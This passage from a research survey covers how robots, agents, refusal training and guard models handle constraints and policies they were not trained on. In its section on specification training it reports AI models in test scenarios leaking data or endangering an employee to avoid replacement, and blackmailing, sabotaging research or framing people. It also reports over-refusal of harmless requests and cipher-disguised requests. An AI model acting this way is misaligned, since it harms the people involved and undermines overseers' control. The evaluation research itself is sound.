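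*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) gives a deeper reason why a constraint learned with one body can be wrong for another. Skilled demonstrators avoid both the failure set and doomed states, from which failure is unavoidable, so the learner forbids both. A car that turns slowly has more doomed states than an agile one. In simulations with an agile car and a sluggish one, the inferred constraints resembled the doomed states of the car used in the demonstrations.

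According to Qadri and colleagues' analysis, an agile robot that inherits a sluggish robot's constraint will be too cautious. A sluggish robot that inherits an agile robot's constraint won't have this problem if the agile robot could escape from any state short of failure itself. If the demonstrator was only moderately agile, the sluggish robot will also be too cautious, because it has to avoid the states from which the demonstrator could no longer prevent failure as well as the obstacle. They suggest collecting demonstrations from several bodies, inferring a constraint from each and forbidding only the states that all of the constraints forbid, but they have not tested this.

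Another option is to keep the constraint fixed and give the safety filter a description of the robot's body. *CrossSafe* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) trained such a filter on four simulated two-armed robots and tested it on a fifth, holding out each robot in turn. The constraint was always to avoid touching a drink carton placed in the robot's path. The filter receives each arm segment's position, speed and distance from nearby objects. The researchers also tested each robot with filters that had trained on it, so every robot has its own ceiling model for comparison.

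| Robot | Collisions, no filter (%) | Collisions, filter trained on this robot and others (%) | Collisions, filter not trained on this robot (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aloha-AgileX | 66.4 | 13.3 | 44.4 |
| ARX-X5 | 75.2 | 42.5 | 40.0 |
| Franka-Panda | 66.0 | 57.1 | 60.4 |
| Piper | 51.6 | 29.3 | 56.0 |
| UR5-WSG | 61.2 | 56.9 | 48.4 |
| Average | 64.1 | 39.8 | 49.8 |

Filters did ten points worse on average on robots they had not been trained on, but the gap varied widely. It was about 30 points on Aloha-AgileX and zero on ARX-X5 and UR5-WSG. On Piper, a filter not trained on that robot did worse than no filter. Filters trained on only one robot had a collision rate of 54.4 per cent on the others, so training on four robots helped a little. Some of these robots may have appeared in the training data of the large model that supplies the filter's view of the scene, in which case they were not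 completely new.

### The same request in a different form

For a language model, the setting includes the form of the answer. Many models that describe images can also point, by giving the coordinates of a spot or a box. A program can then click there, or a robot can reach for the object there. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026) made each of 15,401 harmful requests about images twice, once as a question to answer in words and once as a request to point. One example is a request for an object to put on a conveyor belt so that it will hit somebody.

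All five models refused less often when asked to point than when asked a question. For direct harm, the average refusal rate was 62.9 per cent for questions and 19.4 per cent for pointing. For requests that rely on social stereotypes, such as picking out the drug user in a photograph, the averages were 75.9 and 16.7 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the smallest gap on direct harm, refusing 93.6 per cent of questions and 74.1 per cent of pointing requests. Instructions to refuse harmful requests didn't close the gap for any model that could receive them.

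Shayegani and colleagues then trained two of the models on a small set of refusals, along with harmless requests and ordinary pointing exercises. For Qwen3-VL-8B, they also removed the refusals in one form or the other to see whether training on the remaining form carried over to the missing one. The table shows the percentage of requests refused.

| Requests | Before training (%) | Trained on both forms (%) | Refusals to questions only (%) | Refusals to point only (%) |
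|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harm, question | 78.0 | 92.9 | 86.5 | 95.6 |
| Direct harm, pointing | 9.7 | 96.5 | 1.8 | 94.2 |
| Stereotypes, question | 88.8 | 93.0 | 88.3 | 96.3 |
| Stereotypes, pointing | 15.0 | 92.8 | 0.0 | 91.7 |
| Harmless questions from a separate benchmark | 15.3 | 24.7 | 27.3 | 55.0 |

Training on both forms nearly eliminated the gap and left the model's ordinary pointing ability unchanged. When the model trained only on refusals to questions, the refusals did not carry over to pointing, and pointing refusals fell below their starting level. The ordinary pointing exercises may be responsible, since every pointing example in that training set called for the model to point. That set also had only 20 refusals, compared with 100, although those 20 were enough to make the model refuse more questions involving direct harm.

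A model that learned to refuse requests to point seemed to carry this over to questions. But it also refused 55 per cent of harmless questions, so part of the apparent transfer may be a general tendency to refuse. A test of transfer between two forms of request therefore needs harmless requests in both.

VisionReasoner-7B, the other trained model, writes out its reasoning before it answers, which gives some evidence about the cause. Before the new training, its reasoning favoured refusal for 64.5 per cent of the stereotype requests, but the model pointed at someone in its final answer to over 99 per cent of them. In most cases, then, it detected the problem but did not refuse.

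### Changing one feature at a time

To test the table-clearing robot, the designer starts with the trained setting and changes one feature, such as the mugs, the arm or the task. The clearance stays at two centimetres. Before moving, the robot marks the space it considers forbidden, and the designer checks the marking against the true constraint. The designer then repeats the same scenes with the true forbidden space supplied, so that any remaining violations are failures of compliance. The results might look like this:

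| Feature changed | Trials with a violation | Forbidden space marked correctly | Violations with true space supplied | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 97% | 3% | 95% |
| Mug shape | 24% | 74% | 4% | 92% |
| Arm | 24% | 97% | 23% | 90% |
| Task: loading a dishwasher | 2% | 55% | 2% | 41% |

The robot commits as many violations with the unfamiliar mugs as with the new arm, but the mugs cause failures of recognition, while the arm causes failures of compliance. It commits the fewest violations with the dishwasher, but only because it treats the upper rack, where no demonstrator ever reached, as forbidden. To detect this error, the designer has to include permitted places that the demonstrators never reached in the test.

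Other systems need different records. For the insulin agent, the designer can save the shield's forecasts. If glucose falls too low after the shield forecast that it would stay in range, the shield failed to recognise the danger. If the shield forecast the fall and the agent gave the insulin anyway, the shield recognised the danger but the agent did not comply. For a language model, the designer can compare the model's verdict on a request with its behaviour in each form of answer.

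Each changed setting also needs its own ceiling model. After testing the features one at a time, the designer can change two together, such as the arm and the mugs, and report those results separately. If violations rise by more than the sum of the two individual increases, testing only one feature at a time would have underestimated the risk in a kitchen where both are new.

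## Testing new types of constraint on systems that act

The table-clearing robot has practised obeying limits on clearance and speed, and now its owner wants it never to press on anything with more than five newtons of force. The robot needs a way to receive this rule, such as a text input, and it has to connect the words to its force sensor. It also needs behaviour that can carry the rule out, because an arm that has only learned to grip hard can't press gently, even if its software interprets the rule correctly.

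The language models that improved on IFBench had an advantage on all three. Every prompt stated its constraint, and the models could already read instructions and write in many styles. Leaving the constraint out of the prompt can make a large difference. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a language model on a set of questions that included unanswerable ones. Half the training prompts included an instruction to reply "I don't know" to those. When every test prompt left out the instruction, accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. The model had learned to hold back only when instructed to, and the training prompts without the instruction may even have taught it to answer regardless.

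### Agents that read constraints in words

HazardWorld, a 2020 benchmark by Yang and colleagues, has three types of constraint. A budgetary constraint limits how often the agent may enter a hazard, a relational one sets a minimum distance from it, and a sequential one forbids entering a hazard after contact with another, such as water after grass. Crowd workers wrote 984 sentences stating these constraints for a grid world and 2,381 for a simulated robot. There are far fewer distinct constraints than sentences. For example, the grid has three hazards (lava, water and grass), so only six sequential constraints are possible.

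The agent's interpreter turns each sentence into a map of forbidden cells and a limit on visits to them, which the control policy uses to pick actions. For sequential constraints, a memory network tracks where the agent has been, so that grass, for example, becomes forbidden only after the agent has stepped in water. Yang and colleagues first train the interpreter on data from an agent that moves at random, with the correct markings as targets. They then train the control policy on the interpreter's predictions.

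The agent trained on four fifths of the sentences, and the main test used the rest, which expressed familiar constraints in new wordings. The agent earned up to 11 times as much reward as earlier methods and cut violations by a factor of 1.8. A separate test of new combinations gave the agent several constraints at once after it had trained on one at a time. The software added the maps of forbidden cells together, and the agent did better than another agent that processed text and surroundings in a single network.

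Neither test includes a new type, and this agent is poorly equipped to handle one. Its text input accepts any sentence, but the interpreter can output only forbidden cells and a number of visits, so it can't pass on a force limit of five newtons. Even sequential constraints required the extra memory network. Yang and colleagues present being able to design an interpreter for each type as an advantage, but it also means that a new type may need new engineering.

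Pretrained language models can reduce some of that engineering. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models*, Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 to condense each constraint to its essentials. A smaller model then converted the condensed constraint and a text description of the agent's situation into lists of numbers, called embeddings. If the two embeddings were similar enough, the software counted a violation. The agent learned from this predicted cost, so no programmer had to write a cost function.

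Fine-tuning the smaller model raised the share of violations it caught from 86.6 to 98.0 per cent, and its F1 score from 0.870 to 0.937. In a layout with one winding path through lava, agents committed 3.2 violations per episode with the GPT-3.5 step and 6.8 without it. But each task had only 20 constraints, all of which name a kind of hazard to avoid, and Lou and colleagues do not describe holding any of them out. By the single-check rule, they all belong to one type. The results show that the method works on loosely worded versions of a familiar rule.

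A developer might still use the method to train an agent on a new kind of rule without writing a cost function for it, but the agent would need practice with that rule, so this would not be zero-shot. The descriptions of the agent's situation also come from fixed templates, so the software can't detect excessive force unless a template mentions force.

Checking a rule such as "do not touch lava more than three times" requires knowing what the agent has done over time. In *From Text to Trajectory*, Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2024) therefore compare the constraint with the agent's whole trajectory, the sequence of its states and actions so far. They train one network to embed trajectories and another to embed constraints, so that the two embeddings are similar when the trajectory breaks the constraint. They use over 200 constraints of four types: quantitative, sequential, relational and mathematical.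 A mathematical constraint might give the agent 20 health points, deduct three for each step on lava and two for each step on grass, and require it to survive.

In these tasks, a violation ends the episode, so the true cost arrives only at the last step. The system also assigns smaller costs to the earlier steps that made the violation likely. Because of this earlier feedback, agents trained on the predicted costs broke fewer constraints than agents trained on the true cost in all six comparisons. With one algorithm, the violation rate in the grid world was 28 per cent with predicted costs and 61 per cent with the true cost, at almost the same reward. With another algorithm, the rates in a robot navigation task were 11 and 35 per cent.

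The system's AUC for detecting violations was 0.98, which means that 98 per cent of the time it scores a trajectory that breaks a constraint higher than one that doesn't. About a fifth of its alarms were false. But Dong and colleagues split pairs of trajectories and constraints at random, 80 per cent for training and 20 for testing. Each constraint can occur in many pairs, so most test constraints had probably appeared in training with other trajectories. The "zero-shot" test uses a new environment with a wall of lava, a hazard that the grid world already contained. The cost predictor had no further training for this test, but the agent trained in the new environment using the predicted costs.

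| Test | Constraints | What differs from training |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, main test | three types | wording, map and reward |
| Yang and colleagues, several constraints | the same three types | wording, map and number imposed at once |
| Lou and colleagues | one type, 20 sentences per task | no held-out constraints described |
| Dong and colleagues, detecting violations | four types | pairing of trajectory and constraint |
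| Dong and colleagues, lava wall | avoiding lava | environment |

None of these tests leaves out a type, although the data would allow it. Dong and colleagues could train on quantitative, sequential and relational constraints and hold out the mathematical ones. To test interpretation, they could first check whether the predictor detects violations of the held-out type. They could then give the agent a mathematical constraint without further training and count its violations. A system trained on all four types would provide an upper bound for comparison.

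The designer also has to check that the table-clearing robot isn't obeying the force limit by accident. A robot that always presses lightly will satisfy a five-newton limit whether or not it interprets the rule. The designer can run the same scenes with limits of five and fifty newtons, including some tasks that need a firm push. A robot that interprets the rule should complete those tasks under the fifty-newton limit, and stop or find another way under the five-newton limit.

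### Refusing kinds of harm that training left out

A trained refusal can't take a new rule as input, so the direct way to test a new type of constraint is to leave one category of harm out of refusal training and then test the model on that category. Researchers have published few experiments of this kind. They more often train on one benchmark and test on another.

Han, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior*, did so with SafeSwitch, which adds two parts to a language model. A prober uses the model's internal activity to estimate the probability that the request is harmful and the probability that the model will comply. If the product of the two exceeds 0.5, SafeSwitch turns on a refusal head, a modified final layer that makes refusals more likely. The researchers trained the refusal head on SORRY-Bench, which covers 45 categories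 of harmful instruction, on the TrustLLM benchmark, or on both. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests with which each model complied.

| Model | Tested on | No refusal head | Trained on the other benchmark | Trained on the tested benchmark | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | SORRY-Bench | 58.1 | 29.6 | 13.3 | 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SORRY-Bench | 72.6 | 52.1 | 25.4 | 11.1 |
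| Yi-1.5-9B | SORRY-Bench | 71.8 | 39.6 | 22.4 | 9.0 |
| Ministral-8B | SORRY-Bench | 80.9 | 22.0 | 15.8 | 7.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | TrustLLM | 19.2 | 8.9 | 9.9 | 7.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | TrustLLM | 28.1 | 26.1 | 25.7 | 9.0 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | TrustLLM | 36.8 | 34.3 | 34.3 | 9.5 |
| Ministral-8B | TrustLLM | 37.1 | 20.6 | 19.9 | 12.6 |

On SORRY-Bench, training on TrustLLM achieved 43 to 90 per cent of the reduction in compliance that training on SORRY-Bench itself achieved. On TrustLLM, it made almost no difference which single benchmark the head had trained on. For Qwen and Yi, though, training on either benchmark barely lowered compliance, so those results can't show whether training on one transfers to the other.

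The good results on SORRY-Bench can be explained without transfer to new kinds of harm, because Han and colleagues always trained the prober on SORRY-Bench, even when they trained the refusal head only on TrustLLM. The prober, which recognises harm, had therefore already been trained on the test categories, and only the refusal head, which produces refusals, had not. The two benchmarks may also overlap, since the researchers swapped whole benchmarks without removing shared kinds of harm.

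A refusal head can also appear to transfer because it refuses almost everything. With the head always on, Llama complied with only 2.3 per cent of SORRY-Bench requests, but its score on harmless requests that look harmful fell from 73.5 to 36.5. With the prober and a head trained on both benchmarks, that score recovered to 62.5. The researchers don't report this score for heads trained on one benchmark, so some of those heads' apparent transfer could be indiscriminate refusal.

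### Training on a written specification

A model trained on example refusals has to infer the rule behind them. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that teaches the rule directly. Developers put the relevant part of a safety specification in the prompt, have a reasoning model think through a request and answer it, and then delete the specification from the prompt. Training on the remaining text teaches the model to recall the specification and reason from it. Developers then train the model further with reinforcement learning, using a reward model that is given the specification.

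OpenAI reports strong generalization to unfamiliar safety scenarios. But its main results compare o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which differ in much more than whether they learned from a specification. The results also mostly concern disguised requests. In OpenAI's example, a user asks in a simple letter cipher for a payment method that the police can't trace. The model decodes the request, recalls the rule about facilitating wrongdoing and refuses. The request takes an unusual form, but the developers had already taught the model the rule.

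*Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* also tests disguised requests. It finds that ordinary refusal training makes models rely on superficial shortcuts, and that training them to reason from guidelines makes them more resistant to unfamiliar attacks. This is again evidence about new settings. A fair comparison also has to use the same source of training text. Successors of OpenAI's method often have a stronger model write the reasoning for a weaker one, and *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) finds that larger teacher models respond more safely to the training prompts.

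Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, come closer to isolating the effect of the specification. After pretraining, they train a model on synthetic documents that discuss its specification, then on example conversations. In one experiment, they trained two copies of a model on the same examples of cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy had already trained on documents that attribute these preferences to affordability, and the other on documents that attribute them to a liking for American things. The affordability model then preferred cheaper items in areas such as art and transport, while the America model took more pro-American positions on economics and culture. Since the examples were identical, the documents must have caused the difference.

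The researchers then tested whether models would act unethically to protect themselves. The training conversations were short chats, but in the test the model worked as a company's email agent and discovered that it might be replaced. It could leak data or endanger an employee to avoid being replaced. The table shows how often the models took such actions.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B (%) | Qwen3-32B (%) |
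|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 68 | 54 |
| Example conversations with reasoning, modelled on OpenAI's method | 48 | 14 |
| Documents about the specification, then example conversations | 5 | 7 |

The advantage shrinks with more data. With enough conversations that include reasoning, Qwen3-32B came close to zero without the documents. The specification also explicitly covers self-preservation, so the email test measures whether a known rule extends to a new setting.

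Another experiment by Li and colleagues could be turned into a test of new types of constraint. They wrote three specifications with the same five rules. One states only the rules, one also explains the reasons for them, and one instead adds detailed subrules of the same length as the explanations. Both additions reduced harmful actions, but explanations were better at stopping the model from reinterpreting its safety rules to justify harm. In Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of such reinterpretation fell from 20 per cent to 2 per cent with explanations and to 12 per cent with subrules. If the researchers removed one rule from all the documents and conversations, they could see whether explaining the other four helps the model follow the missing one.

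Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compare training on examples of good behaviour with and without reasons. In tests where Claude Sonnet 4 could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime, it misbehaved 22 per cent of the time. Training on about 10,000 scenarios very similar to the tests, in which the assistant behaved well, lowered this only to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the training data also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and to about 1 per cent with more data.

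Training on a much less similar dataset worked just as well with a twenty-eighth as much text. In this dataset, the assistant advises users who face ethical dilemmas. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, the document in which its developer, Anthropic, describes how it should behave. Without the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent. Some of the users are tempted to evade oversight, so the model has already seen the principle but must now apply it to its own actions.

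Testing a model only on cases similar to its training data can hide such differences. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on scenarios like those in the test, almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training relied on the broader methods.

### A general notion of harm, or a category already covered

If a model refuses a kind of request that its refusal training never included, it may be applying a general notion of harm learned from the other categories. Or it may be following a convention from pretraining, as in the earlier example of legal advice.

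Research on models' internal activity gives some evidence that they have a general notion of harm. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) finds a harmfulness signal shared across categories and separate signals for particular categories. The category signals can also trigger refusals, and they can strengthen the shared signal in later layers. The study covers three models of similar size and one list of categories. It doesn't show where the shared signal came from, and a model could have acquired it in pretraining.

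Kutasov and colleagues argue that models revert to behaviour learned in pretraining when safety training doesn't cover a case. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that its safety training was partly tied to the Claude character. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems behaving well reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't written to address blackmail. Pretraining can therefore either weaken or support safe behaviour in categories that safety training didn't cover.

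Some constraints are hard to infer from the general aim of avoiding harm. The SafeSwitch prober was least accurate on environmental crimes, financial advice and religious promotion, and it missed a request for a sign praising Shinto. *SpecEval* (2025), which checks models against developers' published rules, includes an OpenAI rule that refusals should usually be about one sentence long. Anthropic's models followed OpenAI's specification better overall but did poorly on this rule because their refusals were often long. A developer who wants a chatbot to avoid legal advice can't assume that training it to refuse weapons requests will help.

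To separate the two explanations, a developer could invent a substance and use Li and colleagues' method to teach three copies of a model about it. The substance should cause harm that is easy to understand but unlike anything assistants commonly refuse to help with, such as quietly ruining village water pumps. The developer then gives all three copies the same refusal training, which leaves out sabotage and never mentions the substance, and asks each copy how to make it.

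| What the documents describe | Expected refusals if the model applies a general notion of harm | Expected refusals if it relies on coverage in earlier text |
|---|---|---|
| The substance ruins pumps | many | few |
| The substance ruins pumps, and assistants refuse to explain how to make it | many | many |
| The substance feeds plants | few | few |

The plant-food copy shows whether the model refuses requests just because they are unfamiliar. The developer should also test every copy before refusal training. If the copy given only the information about the ruined pumps already refuses, its notion of harm came from pretraining. If it refuses only after refusal training, the training on other categories caused the refusal.

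In a last run, the developer would state the rule in the prompt to test whether a copy that complied with the request did so only because it had not been given the rule. If the copy now refuses, the developer can fix the problem by stating the rule. If it still explains how to make the substance, the developer can ask it whether the rule forbids the request, to tell whether it failed to interpret the rule or failed to act on it.

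## Testing guard models on a written policy they were not trained on

An organisation whose guard model learned a fixed list of harms has to retrain the model to add a rule outside that list. If the model takes a written policy as input, the organisation can edit the policy instead. This works only if the model applies the edited rules rather than the ones it learned in training.

*AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of guard on DynaBench, a benchmark in which each conversation comes with its own rules, some as ordinary as a ban on emojis. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, a guard built around a fixed list, caught 2.25 per cent of the violations. Every alarm it raised was correct, but its list didn't cover most of what the rules forbade. DynaGuard-8B, a policy-reading guard from the developers of DynaBench, caught 68.9 per cent.

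A guard can still cope with a new policy that resembles those it was trained on. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guards on examples based on more than 150 real policies from eight domains, including finance, education and social media. Different guards did well in different domains, but each performed consistently within a domain. LlamaGuard 4 had F1 scores of 62 to 66 out of 100 on three kinds of social media platform, but only 5 and 6 on two European Union laws, the AI Act and the data protection regulation (GDPR). Granite Guardian (3B) scored 90 on finance and about 71 on social media.

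Scores within a domain are most consistent for social media and human resources. They are less consistent for government regulation, where LLM Guard, which runs on GPT-4o, scored 74.5 on GDPR and 50.8 on the AI Act. A guard model's good result on one company's staff rules is therefore reasonable evidence that it will do well on another company's, but weak evidence that it will do well on a bank's fraud rules.

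### One conversation under three policies

SafePyramid, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, contains 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot, in ten domains such as privacy and fraud. Each conversation comes with three policies, and the policies across all conversations contain 61,699 distinct rules.

At the first level, L0, the rules are independent. About half are relevant to what happened in the conversation, and the rest are distractors on the same topic. L1 keeps these rules word for word and adds about 13 that modify them. Exceptions waive a rule and set another requirement instead, while conditional rules make a rule stricter in certain circumstances. L2 expresses the policy in an invented framework, with definitions of its terms.

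In one conversation, the user is building a smart home device and wants to store families' voice recordings without asking for consent each time. The user mentions a tight deadline and asks for sample code. The chatbot supplies a short upload function, calls it educational and advises consulting a professional. For each level, the table paraphrases one rule that applies to this reply.

| Level | Rule | Did the chatbot break it? |
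|---|---|---|
| L0 | Code for storing recordings must come with advice to consult a professional. | No. It gave that advice. |
| L1 | The L0 rule still applies, but a user who cites a tight deadline must also be warned of legal penalties for deploying the code without resolving consent. | Yes. It gave no such warning. |
| L2 | "Deployment-Ready Material" must not include code before a "Containment Verification". | Yes. It supplied code without the verification. |

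The L2 policy defines Deployment-Ready Material as content that someone could use to build a data system with little further work. A Containment Verification is an exchange in which the chatbot asks for proof of a claimed exemption and the user supplies something checkable, such as a reference number. The user claimed a research exemption, but the chatbot never asked for proof. The model also has to check every other rule. For instance, a separate rule at L0 and L1 forbids the code because the user wants to avoid getting consent.

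The GPT-5.5 scores given earlier, 54.0, 35.3 and 12.9 per cent, are for L0, L1 and L2 respectively. L1 keeps the conversations and original rules from L0 and adds dependence between rules. L2 adds unfamiliar concepts, but it also raises the average number of conditional rules per policy from 7.0 to 10.0 and the average number of exceptions from 5.6 to 6.8. A different language model also wrote the new rules at each level: GPT-5.4 for L0, Gemini 3.1 Pro for L1 and Claude Opus 4.6 for L2.

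L2 also differs from L1 in more than wording. One quality check required each L2 rule to keep the exact logic of its original, but another required "different trigger conditions and different logic". In the example, L1 permits code that comes with the right warnings, while L2 forbids it until somebody has verified the exemption.

L2 therefore tests more than new types. A model may fail because it misunderstands an invented concept, mishandles an exception, or can handle each alone but not both at once. A fourth set of policies, with the independent L0 rules rewritten in invented terms, would help separate these causes. If models did well on that set but badly on L2, unfamiliar concepts alone would not explain the failures.

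### How longer policies lower the score

An exact-set score counts a case as wrong if the model misjudges even one rule. A model that judges each of 20 independent rules with 97 per cent accuracy gets all of them right only 54 per cent of the time ($0.97^{20} \approx 0.54$). SafePyramid's policies grow from an average of 16.1 rules at L0 to 28.7 at L1 and 33.0 at L2, so scores could fall even if models judged each rule equally well at every level.

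GPT-5.5's score at L0 corresponds to about 96.2 per cent accuracy per rule. If that accuracy stayed the same, its score on a policy of $n$ rules would be

$$0.54^{\,n/16.1},$$

which gives 33 per cent at L1 and 28 per cent at L2. The table makes the same calculation for three other models. GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B is an open-weight guard from OpenAI that reads policies.

| Model | L0 actual (%) | L1 expected from length (%) | L1 actual (%) | L2 expected from length (%) | L2 actual (%) |
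|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0 | 33 | 35.3 | 28 | 12.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1 | 38 | 30.4 | 33 | 13.7 |
| Grok 4.3 | 52.7 | 32 | 19.3 | 27 | 3.5 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B | 38.6 | 18 | 2.0 | 14 | 0.2 |

By this calculation, the extra rules could explain all of GPT-5.5's drop from L0 to L1, but only about 5 of the 22 points it loses from L1 to L2. The other three models do worse at both levels than length alone predicts.

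The calculation assumes that all rules are equally hard and that mistakes are independent, which is only roughly true. It also counts conditional rules, which never belong in the answer because when a chatbot fails to meet one, the correct answer names the rule it modifies. Leaving them out raises the expected scores for GPT-5.5 to about 44 per cent at L1 and 42 per cent at L2. Length then explains just over half of the drop to L1 and less of the drop to L2.

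Zhang and colleagues also report a measure that depends less on policy length. Of all the rules that the model named or should have named, it is the share that the model wrongly included or left out. For GPT-5.5 this share is 10.3 per cent at L0, 15.3 at L1 and 30.8 at L2. Dependence between rules therefore adds some errors, and moving from L1 to L2 doubles the rate.

Exact-set scoring also magnifies errors in the answer key, because one wrong label is enough to make a correct answer count as a miss. Language models chose the labels by vote, and experts who reviewed a sample agreed with them over 90 per cent of the time. If one label in a hundred were wrong, a perfect guard would match the key in about 85 per cent of cases at L0 and 72 per cent at L2. The researchers didn't measure how accurately trained people do the task, so the highest realistic score is unknown.

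### Finding the relevant rules and understanding them

In a second experiment, models judged one rule at a time, with the relevant parts of the policy already organised for them. The researchers then combined the verdicts and scored the exact set as before.

| Model | What it receives | L0 (%) | L1 (%) | L2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | whole policy | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | one rule at a time | 47.8 | 51.5 | 12.1 |
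| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B | whole policy | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B | one rule at a time | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |

With this help, GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher at L1 than at L0, even though L1 has more rules. So a longer policy doesn't necessarily lower the score, and the length calculation probably overstates the direct effect of length. Much of the difficulty at L1 seems to come from working out which rules affect one another. The smaller guard gained even more from having this done for it, rising from 2.0 to 42.3 per cent.

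At L2, the same help made no difference to GPT-5.5. Software that lets a model work through a case in steps also helped less at L2 than at L1. On a sample of 900 cases, running Claude Opus 4.7 inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, raised its exact-set score from 33.3 to 41.1 per cent at L1, but only from 19.4 to 20.4 per cent at L2.

*Jev-Guard* (2026) arranges policies in a tree, selects the part that applies and judges the conversation against it. It reports 93.1 per cent accuracy for the selection and 93.7 per cent for the safety verdicts on its own 7,033 cases. Reporting the two steps separately helps a developer see whether an error came from selecting the wrong rules or misapplying the right ones.

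Some errors in SafePyramid are more serious in practice than others. In one L0 case, a rule barred the chatbot from suggesting that AI could qualify as a co-author because of how much text it wrote. The chatbot mentioned that "some might argue" for credit, then explained that most guidelines rule out AI co-authors. GPT-5.5 matched the words to the rule and wrongly flagged the reply. Mistakes of this kind made up 54 per cent of the sampled GPT-5.5 errors on rules that the conversation was meant to settle, and they could block a harmless reply.

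A common but less damaging error at L2 is to list a conditional rule as broken in its own right, instead of listing only the rule that the condition modifies. GPT-5.5's rate of such false alarms rose from 2 per cent per case at L1 to 26 per cent at L2. This may not matter to an organisation that only needs to block the conversation, as long as the guard also finds a real violation, but it would matter a great deal to one that has to tell users which rule they broke.

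The scores leave out cases that a model refused to judge. GPT-5.5 refused 7.9 per cent of cases, and counting those as failures would lower its average exact-set score from 34.9 to about 32 per cent. All these results come from models available by June 2026, so newer models would need to be tested separately.

### Training on one policy and testing on another

SafePyramid can't show how training on one policy affects performance on another, because the developers of commercial models don't publish all their training data. Researchers who train their own guards can test this directly. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) did so with 62 pairs of images. Each pair contains an unsafe image and a copy edited to remove the harmful part, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. People labelled the images under five policies. Policy 1 permits all the images,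 while policy 5 forbids even a kiss, and 59 per cent of the images are unsafe under it.

The researchers trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a model that reads images and text, on labelled examples from a single policy. The table gives F1 scores, except under policy 1, where no image is unsafe and the table gives accuracy instead.

| Trained on | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Policy 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
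| None of them | 47.5 | 20.6 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 70.3 |
| Policy 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy 4 | 62.7 | 14.6 | 41.0 | 73.7 | 58.4 |
| Policy 5 | 40.7 | 19.2 | 41.0 | 73.0 | 84.4 |

Piao and colleagues' results are more mixed than their conclusion that existing guards can't generalize across policies. The copy trained on policy 1 learned to call everything safe, as any model would if its training data contained only that answer. The copy trained on policy 4 transferred badly to policy 5, scoring 26 points below the copy trained on policy 5, which serves as the ceiling, and 12 points below the untrained model. But the copy trained on policy 5 transferred to policy 4 with almost no loss, scoring 73.0 against a ceiling of 73.7.

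Scores on policies 2 and 3 were already low before training. No model was trained on either policy for comparison, so it is unclear whether the policies are unfamiliar or just difficult. Reinforcement learning did less damage but also taught the models less. The researchers' best method averaged 49.4 across the five policies, compared with 48.7 for the untrained model.

*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test covering 28 policies. Each policy combines a category of risk, such as nudity, with a setting, such as medical education or a family platform. The researchers held out 12 policies for testing. Their 7-billion-parameter guard had an F1 score of 86.8 on familiar policies and 67.0 on held-out ones.

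Human reviewers scored 89.1 on the familiar policies and 91.1 on the held-out ones, so people found the held-out policies no harder. But the held-out policies were harder for most models, including the one the researchers used to build their guard, which scored 29.0 and 12.1 before the new training. Part of the 20-point gap may therefore come from difficulty. The held-out policies also use the same seven categories of risk as the familiar ones, so many of them are closer to new values of a known type than to new types.

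A guard can score well on F1 without reading the policy. Song and colleagues therefore added a score that gives credit only when a guard judges the same image correctly under two policies that disagree about it. On familiar policies, Qwen2.5-VL-3B had an F1 score of 65.9 but a paired score of only 2.0. It was right half the time, much like a guard that flags every image. They also retested a guard trained with the reinforcement learning method of Piao and colleagues. Its paired scores were 6.3 on familiar policies and 1.6 on held-out ones, while the new guard scored 73.8 and 70.4.

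Training on more policies helps mainly with similar policies. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained a small guard model on 1,000 safety cases, each presented in several forms, such as a single request, a conversation and a record of an agent's actions. They then added data based on policies from the training portion of PolicyGuardBench, a benchmark for agents.

| Benchmark | F1 without added policies | F1 with added policies |
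|---|---|---|
| PolicyGuardBench | 64.78 | 70.26 |
| DynaBench | 74.93 | 75.32 |
| ATBench | 66.40 | 66.54 |

The gain was largest on PolicyGuardBench because the added policies came from the same safety domain. DynaBench also tests policies supplied with each case, but the score there barely changed. ATBench tests whether a guard can spot unsafe behaviour in long records of agents' actions.

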